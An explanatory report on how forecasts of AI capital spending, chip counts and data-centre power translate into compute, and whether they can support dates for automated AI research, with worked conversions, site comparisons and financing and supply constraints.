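# Linking forecasts of AI spending and power use to dates for automated AI research

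## What is being forecast and how the pieces connect

Forecasts of AI progress often start from quantities such as money, electricity and computer chips, and end with a date by which AI systems will do some kind of work that people do now. In this report, that work is AI research, which means devising better training methods, running experiments to test them, and building the next generation of systems. A linked forecast derives, or appears to derive, a date for automating this work from a forecast of spending, power or computing capacity.

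OpenAI, for example, has both a target date for automated AI research and plans to spend heavily on computing. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an "automated AI researcher". A company presentation prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

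OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research progress, but it does not derive its March 2028 date for automated AI research from a budget or a power plan. Readers who see both the spending figures and the date will tend to connect them anyway. Whether they should depends on the steps between spending and automated research.

### From dollars to research, and back

AI spending pays for chips and buildings, which need electricity to supply compute. Developers use that compute to build AI systems. At some level of capability, those systems can automate research, which may then speed up further progress. These steps rest on different kinds of claim, and confidence should fall along the chain.

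Companies report their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Dividing the chip portion by chip prices gives a rough count of the chips bought. Capex differs from the cost of developing a model because the hardware is used for years and for other work. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, projects that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2030 will cost about $200 billion on current trends. Developing any one model would cost only billions. Past capex is among the best-known quantities in the chain. Planned spending is less certain, and announced figures may not all cover the same things. OpenAI's public figure in February was about $600 billion, but Stan cautions that it covered "compute" while the July figure also covered infrastructure, so part of the increase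 may come from a change of definition.

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined processing speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's later B100 has about 1.7 times the performance of an H100, so 10,000 B100s are about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

The electricity that AI chips use can be calculated from their number and the power each one draws. Power is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and the energy used over time in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is the energy delivered by one GW over a thousand hours, or about six weeks. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 3.7 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024. At 700 watts each, they draw about 2.6 GW, and running them non-stop for a year uses about 23 TWh. The number of chips that can run can also be calculated from the available power, so a power forecast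 can serve as a check on a chip forecast. If a company's planned chips need far more power than it can get, some of them will sit unused.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Computing capacity is measured in FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI's figures, the largest AI cluster of 2020 could perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and the largest training runs of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP if trends hold. The 2020 cluster would have needed more than 3,000 years for one such run.

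Developers divide their compute among three uses. Training compute produces the final model, for instance in a two-month run on one large cluster. Experiment compute runs research trials, such as training twenty small models to compare two recipes. Inference compute runs finished models, as when a chatbot answers a question. In the company allocations that Epoch AI collected, inference took 60 to 80 percent of combined training and inference compute. A forecast of total compute therefore doesn't show how much researchers will get, which companies decide and revise mostly in private.

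OpenAI has published one example of such a revision. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra, then its newest and most capable model, for security reasons. Over the following week, in the training jobs OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Total use barely changed, so an outside observer counting chips or megawatts would not have noticed the shift away from Astra-class work.

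The share of the world's AI capacity that one training run uses also limits how far these trends can be extrapolated. Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it ran. It expected compute per run to grow four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold. If runs do not get longer, at those rates one run would use every AI chip in the world within five to seven years, so at least one of the growth rates has to change by the early 2030s.

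Unlike the previous link, the link from compute to capability is an empirical regularity, which has held so far but which nobody can derive. According to Epoch AI, once scores on a test have started to rise with scale, more scale usually raises them further in a predictable way. If every system still fails a test, nobody can say how much compute it will take for scores to start rising. Even where the regularity holds, it is loose. Across models from different developers, training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

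Much of the remainder comes from better algorithms, which forecasters account for with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how much more efficiently algorithms use it than in a base year. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an earlier essay, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved about every nine months. At that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP eighteen months after the base year counts as 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. According to the essay, progress on one test probably overstates progress in general, since some of the gains come from tricks that work only on that test.

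Capability also needs a unit. A common choice is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours has a 50% time horizon of three hours. The best-known series of time horizons comes from the testing organisation METR. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, reports that the 50% horizon in this series doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace recently.

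A horizon is always specific to a set of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up that shares its main title with the September report, estimates that by October agents working alone completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research work at a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data prove that horizons measured on benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real research, because benchmark designers favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. His data call for some caution because they come from OpenAI and Google reporting on AI use inside their own companies, but the gap he describes matters to anyone who uses a benchmark curve to forecast when AI research will be automated.

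If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, an error by a factor *k* in the compute that a milestone requires moves its date by ln *k* / ln *g* years. The middle of Epoch AI's range for training runs is a *g* of 4.5. At that rate, a 43 percent error in compute, the gap between OpenAI's February and July spending figures, moves the date by about three months. A hundredfold error in the requirement moves it by about three years. Errors that large are quite possible. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the human brain's computing power, which some forecasters use as a stand-in for the requirement, differ by orders of magnitude.

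The next thing to forecast is research automation, meaning AI doing the work of AI research. Forecasters need to define it before any evidence can help. OpenAI says it has already reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI describes the system planned for 2028 as a researcher working under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the goal in October 2025, Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean an AI that handles entire research projects. These systems might arrive years apart, and readers cannot work out from chip data which one a date refers to.

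The feedback from automated research to faster progress is a causal model, and probably the hardest part of the chain to test. A forecaster has to estimate how much faster research would go if AI did more of it and nothing else changed, but at a growing company other things change at the same time. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that the rise was associated with use of Codex, its coding agent. It adds that its available compute had also grown a great deal, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the agents.

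How quickly automated researchers could improve AI depends a good deal on where better algorithms come from. Epoch AI's essay considers three sources: theoretical insight, ideas that work only once the hardware is big enough, and trial and error that itself uses compute. If insight is the main source, a large population of automated researchers could improve algorithms much faster than the chip supply grows. If scale and trial and error matter most, those researchers would spend their time waiting for hardware, a limit called the compute bottleneck. The essay tentatively favors the hardware explanation because in several fields, including chess engines, algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress, and this would be an odd coincidence if theory alone drove the algorithms.

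AI spending is partly a result of capability as well as a cause of it. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), which discusses OpenAI's compute strategy, describes better models leading to better products, and better products to more demand. The revenue can then pay for more data centres. We therefore can't tell how much spending and capability have each driven the other just from the fact that both have risen.

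### Four readings of "linked"

A forecaster who links AI spending and power use to a date for automated AI research could mean at least four things by that link. Even if spending and power use grow as forecast, the implications for the date depend on which one the forecaster meant.

Compute may be necessary, meaning that an automated researcher is impossible below some minimum amount. OpenAI's phrase "gating factor" fits this reading. If it is right, a compute forecast can give an earliest date for automated research but not a latest one. Late data centres could delay the milestone, but finishing them on time might not be enough, because automated research might also need a new idea, a kind of training data, or a way to run the system safely.

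The claim that compute is sufficient is much stronger. It means that once enough compute exists, the milestone will follow, either with present methods or with improvements that arrive in time. Sarma and colleagues call a version of this question, whether scaling current methods will produce general intelligence, arguably the central disagreement in the field. Proponents point out that the relation between scale and performance has held over several orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason for it to fail at the next one. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun answer that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that more of the same training will not supply them. Forecasters who set their date by when hardware will match the brain rely on compute being sufficient, and Sarma and colleagues observe that these forecasters assume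 brain-sized compute will lead to general intelligence without demonstrating it. Epoch AI more carefully extrapolates compute and test scores to 2030 and states explicitly that this does not predict when general intelligence will arrive.

A forecaster can also drop the threshold and claim only that compute changes the speed of progress. More compute allows more experiments a month and larger training runs, so the milestone comes sooner. To date the milestone this way, the forecaster has to estimate how many months a doubling of compute would save. OpenAI's follow-up contains a rough, related estimate. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. These are opinions from people whose employer sells the agents, and they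 measure how much compute the agents are worth to researchers, not how much time extra compute would save. Still, they concern a trade-off at the margin, which is also what the forecaster has to estimate.

The last possibility is that compute plays no causal role. Spending may only reflect what investors believe, and it is evidence about the date because investors may know something about it. Sarma and colleagues call this the "Market Weight Signal" and give some reasons to discount it. The firms that spend the most also make the boldest claims about timing, so their budgets and their forecasts are hardly independent. Firms may also spend because they fear that a rival will get there first, or because they expect customers. The presentation that Stan describes projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which could justify many data centres even if no system in them does research.

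The readings are compatible, and it seems quite likely that compute is necessary and affects speed but is not sufficient. But many published forecasts do not state which reading they rely on. One way to find out is to ask what the forecaster would change if half of the planned capacity were going to arrive two years late. A forecaster who thinks compute is merely necessary should move the date only if the remaining half falls short of the requirement. One who thinks it is sufficient should delay the date by however much later the threshold will be reached, and one who thinks it governs speed should delay the date by some fraction of the two years. If the forecaster treats spending as a sign of belief, the response should depend on why the capacity is late. Investors losing confidence should change the forecast a good deal, but a shortage of electrical transformers should not change it. OpenAI's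 account of its March 2028 target is compatible with any of these answers.

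## Converting dollars and watts into usable compute

Forecasters can convert a budget or a power supply into FLOP with a few multiplications. They know most of the multipliers to within about a factor of two, which is less uncertainty than in the other steps of the forecast. Larger errors usually come from applying a correct multiplier to the wrong quantity, such as a company's total spending when only part of it buys AI chips.

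### From spending to a training run

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at nearly $700 billion, but some of this pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance. The share spent on AI servers varies widely by company. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) estimates that the share in 2024 was 55 percent at Microsoft, 50 percent at Meta, 42 percent at Google and 33 percent at Amazon, and expected all four to rise in 2025.

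Even in a data centre built only for AI, about a third of the money goes to things other than computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works account for the other $12 billion.

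The next step is to divide the hardware budget by the price per chip. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study of a very large training run spread over many sites, uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 B200 chips. At about $3 million a rack, each chip costs roughly $42,000, including its share of the server.

A site needs much more power than its chips alone draw. A B200 draws about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) at full load, but the whole rack draws 132 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking. Other computing equipment at the site adds 10 to 14 percent. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 40 percent, which corresponds to a power usage effectiveness (PUE, the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power) of 1.2 to 1.4. With a PUE of 1.35, the site needs about 2.7 kW per chip. The overhead is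 proportionally larger for older chips. Using Epoch AI's overhead figures for the H100's generation, each 700-watt H100 needs about 2.1 kW of site power.

Chip makers publish a peak speed for each chip. Epoch AI bases H100-equivalents on the peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100. A B200 reaches 5 × 10¹⁵, which makes it about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Two conventions can cause errors of a factor of two. Nvidia usually quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure, but most frontier training runs probably don't use it. A GB200 is strictly a pair of B200 chips, but people in the industry who say "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 single chips.

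No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak arithmetic that goes into training the model. Epoch AI has found values from 17 to 55 percent in past runs. A run's compute is the peak speed of its chips multiplied by utilisation and by its duration in seconds.

Epoch AI's study applies these steps to a cluster with 10 GW of total site power:

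- One rack needs 132 kW × 1.1 × 1.35 = 196 kW of site power.
- 10 GW ÷ 196 kW gives about 51,000 racks, which hold 3.7 million chips.
- 51,000 racks × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second each gives 1.8 × 10²² FLOP per second, which the study rounds to 2 × 10²².
- 1.8 × 10²² × 30 percent utilisation × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 5 × 10²⁸.

This is about 100 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run when the study appeared. The racks would cost about $150 billion and the buildings about $90 billion.

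The result depends heavily on the chip. The same 10 GW could power about 4.8 million H100s, with a combined peak of 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. A 100-day run at 30 percent utilisation would then provide 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about half as much as in the original example. If utilisation also fell to 17 percent, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 3.4 times less than in the original example. That difference equals about ten months of growth if compute per run grows 4.5-fold a year.

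A real fleet can deliver even less compute for the same power. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia AI chips installed at the end of 2024 also needed about 10 GW, but their combined peak was only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. At 17 percent utilisation, that fleet would produce about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, an eighth of the original answer. The gap comes partly from older chips such as the A100 and partly from the number format. Epoch AI used 16-bit speeds for the old fleet and 8-bit speeds for the new cluster, and an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed.

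### A check against Abilene

Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is a good test of these factors because the companies involved have disclosed an unusual amount about it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026, with 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. It estimates the capital cost at $31.2 billion.

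The power estimated from the number of chips at Abilene closely matches reported figures. Epoch AI assumes about 50,000 B200-class chips per building. At 1.8 kW each plus 14 percent for other equipment, they should need about 104 MW. Crusoe, the site's developer, reported 103 MW per building, and Oracle told investors in September that six buildings had 618 MW. Scaled up to 10 GW of site power, Abilene would have a peak of about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, which also agrees with the 10 GW example.

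The cost is harder to check. Epoch AI calculated its $31.2 billion estimate by multiplying 824 MW by $38 billion per gigawatt, so dividing the cost by the power only returns the factor it assumed. A somewhat better test uses the rack price. Abilene's 400,000 chips fill about 5,600 racks, which cost $17 billion at $3 million each. Buildings at $12 million per megawatt bring the total to about $27 billion, roughly 15 percent below Epoch AI's estimate. The whole difference is in the hardware, and could be explained by networking, which the rack price leaves out. Neither total is what the owners paid.

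Cost per gigawatt also depends on which measure of power the forecaster divides by. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The later figure of $38 billion is per gigawatt of IT power, which is more than server power but less than total site power. The three figures are nearly the same cost estimate divided by different measures of power. A forecaster who multiplied a site's 10 GW of total power by the $44 billion figure would get $440 billion instead of about $300 billion.

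The chips matter as much as the power when comparing sites. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the largest operating AI data centres:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.18 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 |
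| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1.14 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1.21 |

New Carlisle, where Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, has more power than Abilene but less compute. Applying Abilene's ratio of compute to power would overstate New Carlisle's compute by more than half. The power figures are also estimates, based mostly on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

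### Who uses the compute, and for what

The industry's total compute is a poor guide to how much the leading developers have. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take months to install, probably only about 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20 to 30 percent of this running compute. That range excludes the laboratories inside Google and Meta. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they also need it for cloud customers and for recommending posts and advertisements.

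Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has more recent estimates for December 2025, with wide ranges:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
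| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of 16 million. If only 12 million were running, the five laboratories used about half. The rest served smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and recommendations, among other things.

These shares will probably rise. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's. Until then, a laboratory can gain compute without any increase in the industry total, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

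Each laboratory then divides its compute between research and customers. Some of the best evidence on this split comes from Anthropic's IPO filing, which reports $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of those costs, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models took at least 66 percent, up from about half. For all of 2025, Epoch AI relies on press reports, which imply that about 60 percent went to research and development.

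Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. On this estimate, OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives a smaller share to inference than the 60 to 80 percent in the company allocations used in *AI in 2030*. Applying that older range to Anthropic would understate its research compute by about half.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. If final runs took the same share of research compute in 2025, they used about 5 percent of OpenAI's compute that year, or about half a percent of the world's. This is consistent with the estimate that one frontier run uses 2.5 percent of world capacity while it lasts, because runs last only a few months.

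It is hard to predict how AI companies will divide their compute. Anthropic's share for research rose over the past year, but OpenAI's fell from 2024 to 2025. Anthropic also says that customers want more compute than it has, so the low share it uses to serve them may partly reflect the shortage, and some new capacity could go to customers first. Dean projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data, and about 20 percent each for training runs and outside customers. Most of the remainder would run automated AI researchers. That projection assumes the rapid progress of the AI 2027 scenario, so using it as evidence for a short timeline would be circular.

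### Common errors

**Energy and power.** Electricity statistics often give the energy used in a year, while data-centre developers give the power a site can draw. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, which is an average of 1 GW. AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of the power they can draw, so one that used as much energy as Seattle would need a larger capacity, about 1.5 GW at 70 percent. Consumption given in "gigawatts per year" is usually a sign that energy and power have been confused. Another sign is a site whose annual energy in TWh exceeds 8.76 times its capacity in GW, which is impossible because a year has 8,760 hours.

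The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, has a planned capacity of 2 GW and 4.2 million H100-equivalents, but none of it was running when Epoch AI reviewed the project's US sites in 2026. Plans can also change. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site. Someone adding up old and new announcements could easily count the same expansion twice. Phrases such as "up to" and "at full build-out" suggest that a figure includes capacity that isn't operating yet, as does the lack of a date on which the chips start work.

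**Total and AI-only capex.** Dividing total capex by the cost of AI hardware overstates new AI capacity, because total capex includes other spending. The hyperscalers' $700 billion, divided by $26 billion of hardware per gigawatt, gives 27 GW of new IT power. If only half of the money buys AI servers, which is near the top of the 2024 shares, the result is about 13 GW. Using the full $38 billion per gigawatt does not fix the error, since that figure covers only AI data centres. The error usually shows up as an implied chip count higher than the number chip makers sold.

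OpenAI's best-known site, Abilene, had about 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the company used about 1.74 million in total. Estimating OpenAI's compute from Abilene alone would have understated it almost sevenfold. A site also doesn't necessarily devote all its compute to one training run. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2.

A training run can also exceed the capacity of the largest site. In the 10 GW example, 23 sites each process part of every batch of training data, then combine their results before starting the next batch. A batch takes about 4.8 seconds, and the exchange over 4,800 km of optical fibre takes about 0.22 seconds, so the run lasts at most 5 percent longer. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost about $410 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the buildings and chips. It still expects companies to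 prefer single large sites where they can get the power, because these are simpler to run.

Holding the price of compute constant is risky because chips keep improving, so a dollar buys more FLOP each year. Dean forecasts that the total cost per H100-equivalent will fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027. A trillion dollars buys 25 million H100-equivalents at the first price and 67 million at the second. Holding dollars per watt constant is much safer, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. If dollars per watt stay constant while compute gets cheaper, compute per watt has to rise. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies about 40 percent more compute per watt each year. A forecast that shows compute and spending rising in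 exact proportion for several years has probably left this improvement out.

Even a correct count of H100-equivalents can miss improvements in how well chips run trained models, which also depends on factors such as memory speed. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Peak FLOP per second is therefore a better measure for training runs than for the number of agents a company can run.

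## Checking whether the capacity will arrive and be used on time

A compute forecast fails if any one of its inputs comes late. To check it, a forecaster can work out how much money, how many chips and how much power it requires, when construction would have to start, and whether the developer would use the capacity once it is built. For example, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its partners have to add about 10 GW in two years.

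At about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, 10 GW costs $300 billion, of which about $200 billion goes to computing hardware. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its latest quarter, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on the German investor site Aktiencheck. The hardware therefore equals about six months of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which seems feasible over two years. Building the sites in time is harder. Outside forecasts put OpenAI's capacity at 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, which leaves 6 to 7 GW to add in 2027. That is roughly four to six sites the size of Colossus 2, the largest now operating, and most of them would have to be well under construction already.

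### Lead times

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho argue that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, since they would lose too much if the returns disappointed. They prefer to invest in steps, see what each step earns, and then decide on the next. Each step takes at least as long as its lead time, which runs from planning a new AI model to deploying it. As the sums grow, developers run into slower kinds of work:

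| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

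Edelman and Ho estimate from this that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The table fits that rule fairly well. The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases.

They then apply the rule to OpenAI, which they think had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth, about 67 times as much, in a little over five years, or around 2030. Longer lead times move the date to about 2035, which corresponds to growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

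The trillion-dollar cluster is delayed by about five years because Edelman and Ho let the extra waits accumulate as compute grows. Adding one year per tenfold step instead would delay it by less than two years. They don't give a formula for how the waits accumulate, so the 2035 date is much less certain than the lead times in the table.

The essay is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main estimate is about a year per tenfold increase, but near the end it says the figure could plausibly be "4 months instead of 8 months". The table supports a year better than eight months. If the true figure were four months and the delay shrank in proportion, the trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed by less than two years.

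Edelman and Ho give several other reasons why the slowdown could be milder. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years. A government could pay to speed up construction, and developers can apply for permits before they have the funding. Investors might learn to predict the returns on a model before anyone deploys it. But the essay leaves out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough construction workers. The argument applies to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

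Spending has so far grown faster than the essay's trend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. The essay's trend of 2.2-fold growth would have given about $35 billion. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030. OpenAI mostly rents its compute, so its 2026 spending pays for data centres that its partners began in 2024 and 2025.

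OpenAI's longer-term plan looks more like the slowdown. If spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a constant rate, it has to grow by only about 65 percent a year to total $856 billion by 2030. That 1.65-fold annual growth is closer to the 1.5-fold path than to the 2.2-fold trend.

### Money

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Other counts are a few billion lower, partly because some leave out finance leases. The companies are running short of their own cash to pay for this. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports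 that Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier.

The four companies have been able to borrow so far. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscaler capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave the companies $163 billion short.

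Negative cash flow makes construction depend on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds within weeks, but it doesn't show that money has begun to limit construction. A clearer sign would be a company that lowers its capex forecast and blames the cost of funding. None of the four did so in October, and Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of AI development.

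Weaker borrowers are already having more trouble. In August, Nvidia cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (Fakti.bg, 2026) reports that OpenAI also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and accepted a lower valuation.

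OpenAI probably won't run out of money in 2027. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $40 billion in 2027. But that forecast assumes revenue will triple to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would use up about $75 billion.

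Oracle, which supplies much of OpenAI's capacity, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029. By then it wants to pay for growth without outside funding, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). A forecaster who extrapolates today's spending growth to 2030 has to assume that other companies will more than make up for Oracle's decline.

### Chips and memory

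Chip supply still seems to be growing quickly. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in one quarter and forecasts sales of about $130 billion for the next, though the forecast may also cover its smaller businesses. But the price of renting chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Rental prices normally fall as newer chips arrive, so the rise shows that chips already in operation were scarce.

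A forecaster can't tell from rental prices alone whether chips or places to run them are in short supply. A chip shortage leaves finished, powered data centres partly empty, while a shortage of power or buildings leaves chips in storage. In late 2026, chip sales are rising and data centres are running late, which suggests that power or buildings are the limit.

Higher memory prices can limit compute even before memory runs short. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expects capex to accelerate in the first half of 2027 partly because memory and storage cost more, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). A forecaster who converts that extra spending into compute at the old prices will overestimate the compute it buys. If more expensive memory raises the price of a server by 10 percent, the same budget buys about 9 percent fewer servers.

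Factories may be the main limit on chip supply in 2030. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, produced the equivalent of one to two million H100s in 2024, according to Edelman and Ho. Equipment for an existing factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and about two years in total to bring into full use. A new factory takes four to five years, so one that TSMC decides on today will add little before 2031. Additional supply for 2030 therefore has to come from upgrades to existing factories and from new ones that chip makers have already begun.

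### Electricity

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI, is the most detailed public forecast of AI's power demand. It calculates the growth in power for the largest training runs by dividing the growth in their compute by the growth in their duration and in energy efficiency. It assumes that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, runs get 10 to 20 percent longer, and hardware becomes 33 to 52 percent more efficient. Power then grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest run, which needed about 100 MW in early 2025, would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

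EPRI expects power demand from all AI data centres worldwide to grow from about 10 GW in 2025 to more than 100 GW in 2030, with about half of it in the United States. It did not model whether utilities could supply that power, and it doubts that anyone can say yet whether a 10 GW training run is feasible by 2030.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a lower forecast. The base case in its *Energy and AI* (2025) has all the world's data centres using about 945 TWh in 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. One of EPRI's methods gives 120 GW of AI capacity in 2030, which would use about 740 TWh a year if it ran at 70 percent on average. That would leave about 200 TWh of the IEA's total for all other computing, which used around 350 TWh in 2024. The two forecasts can hardly both be right unless the electricity use of other computing falls.

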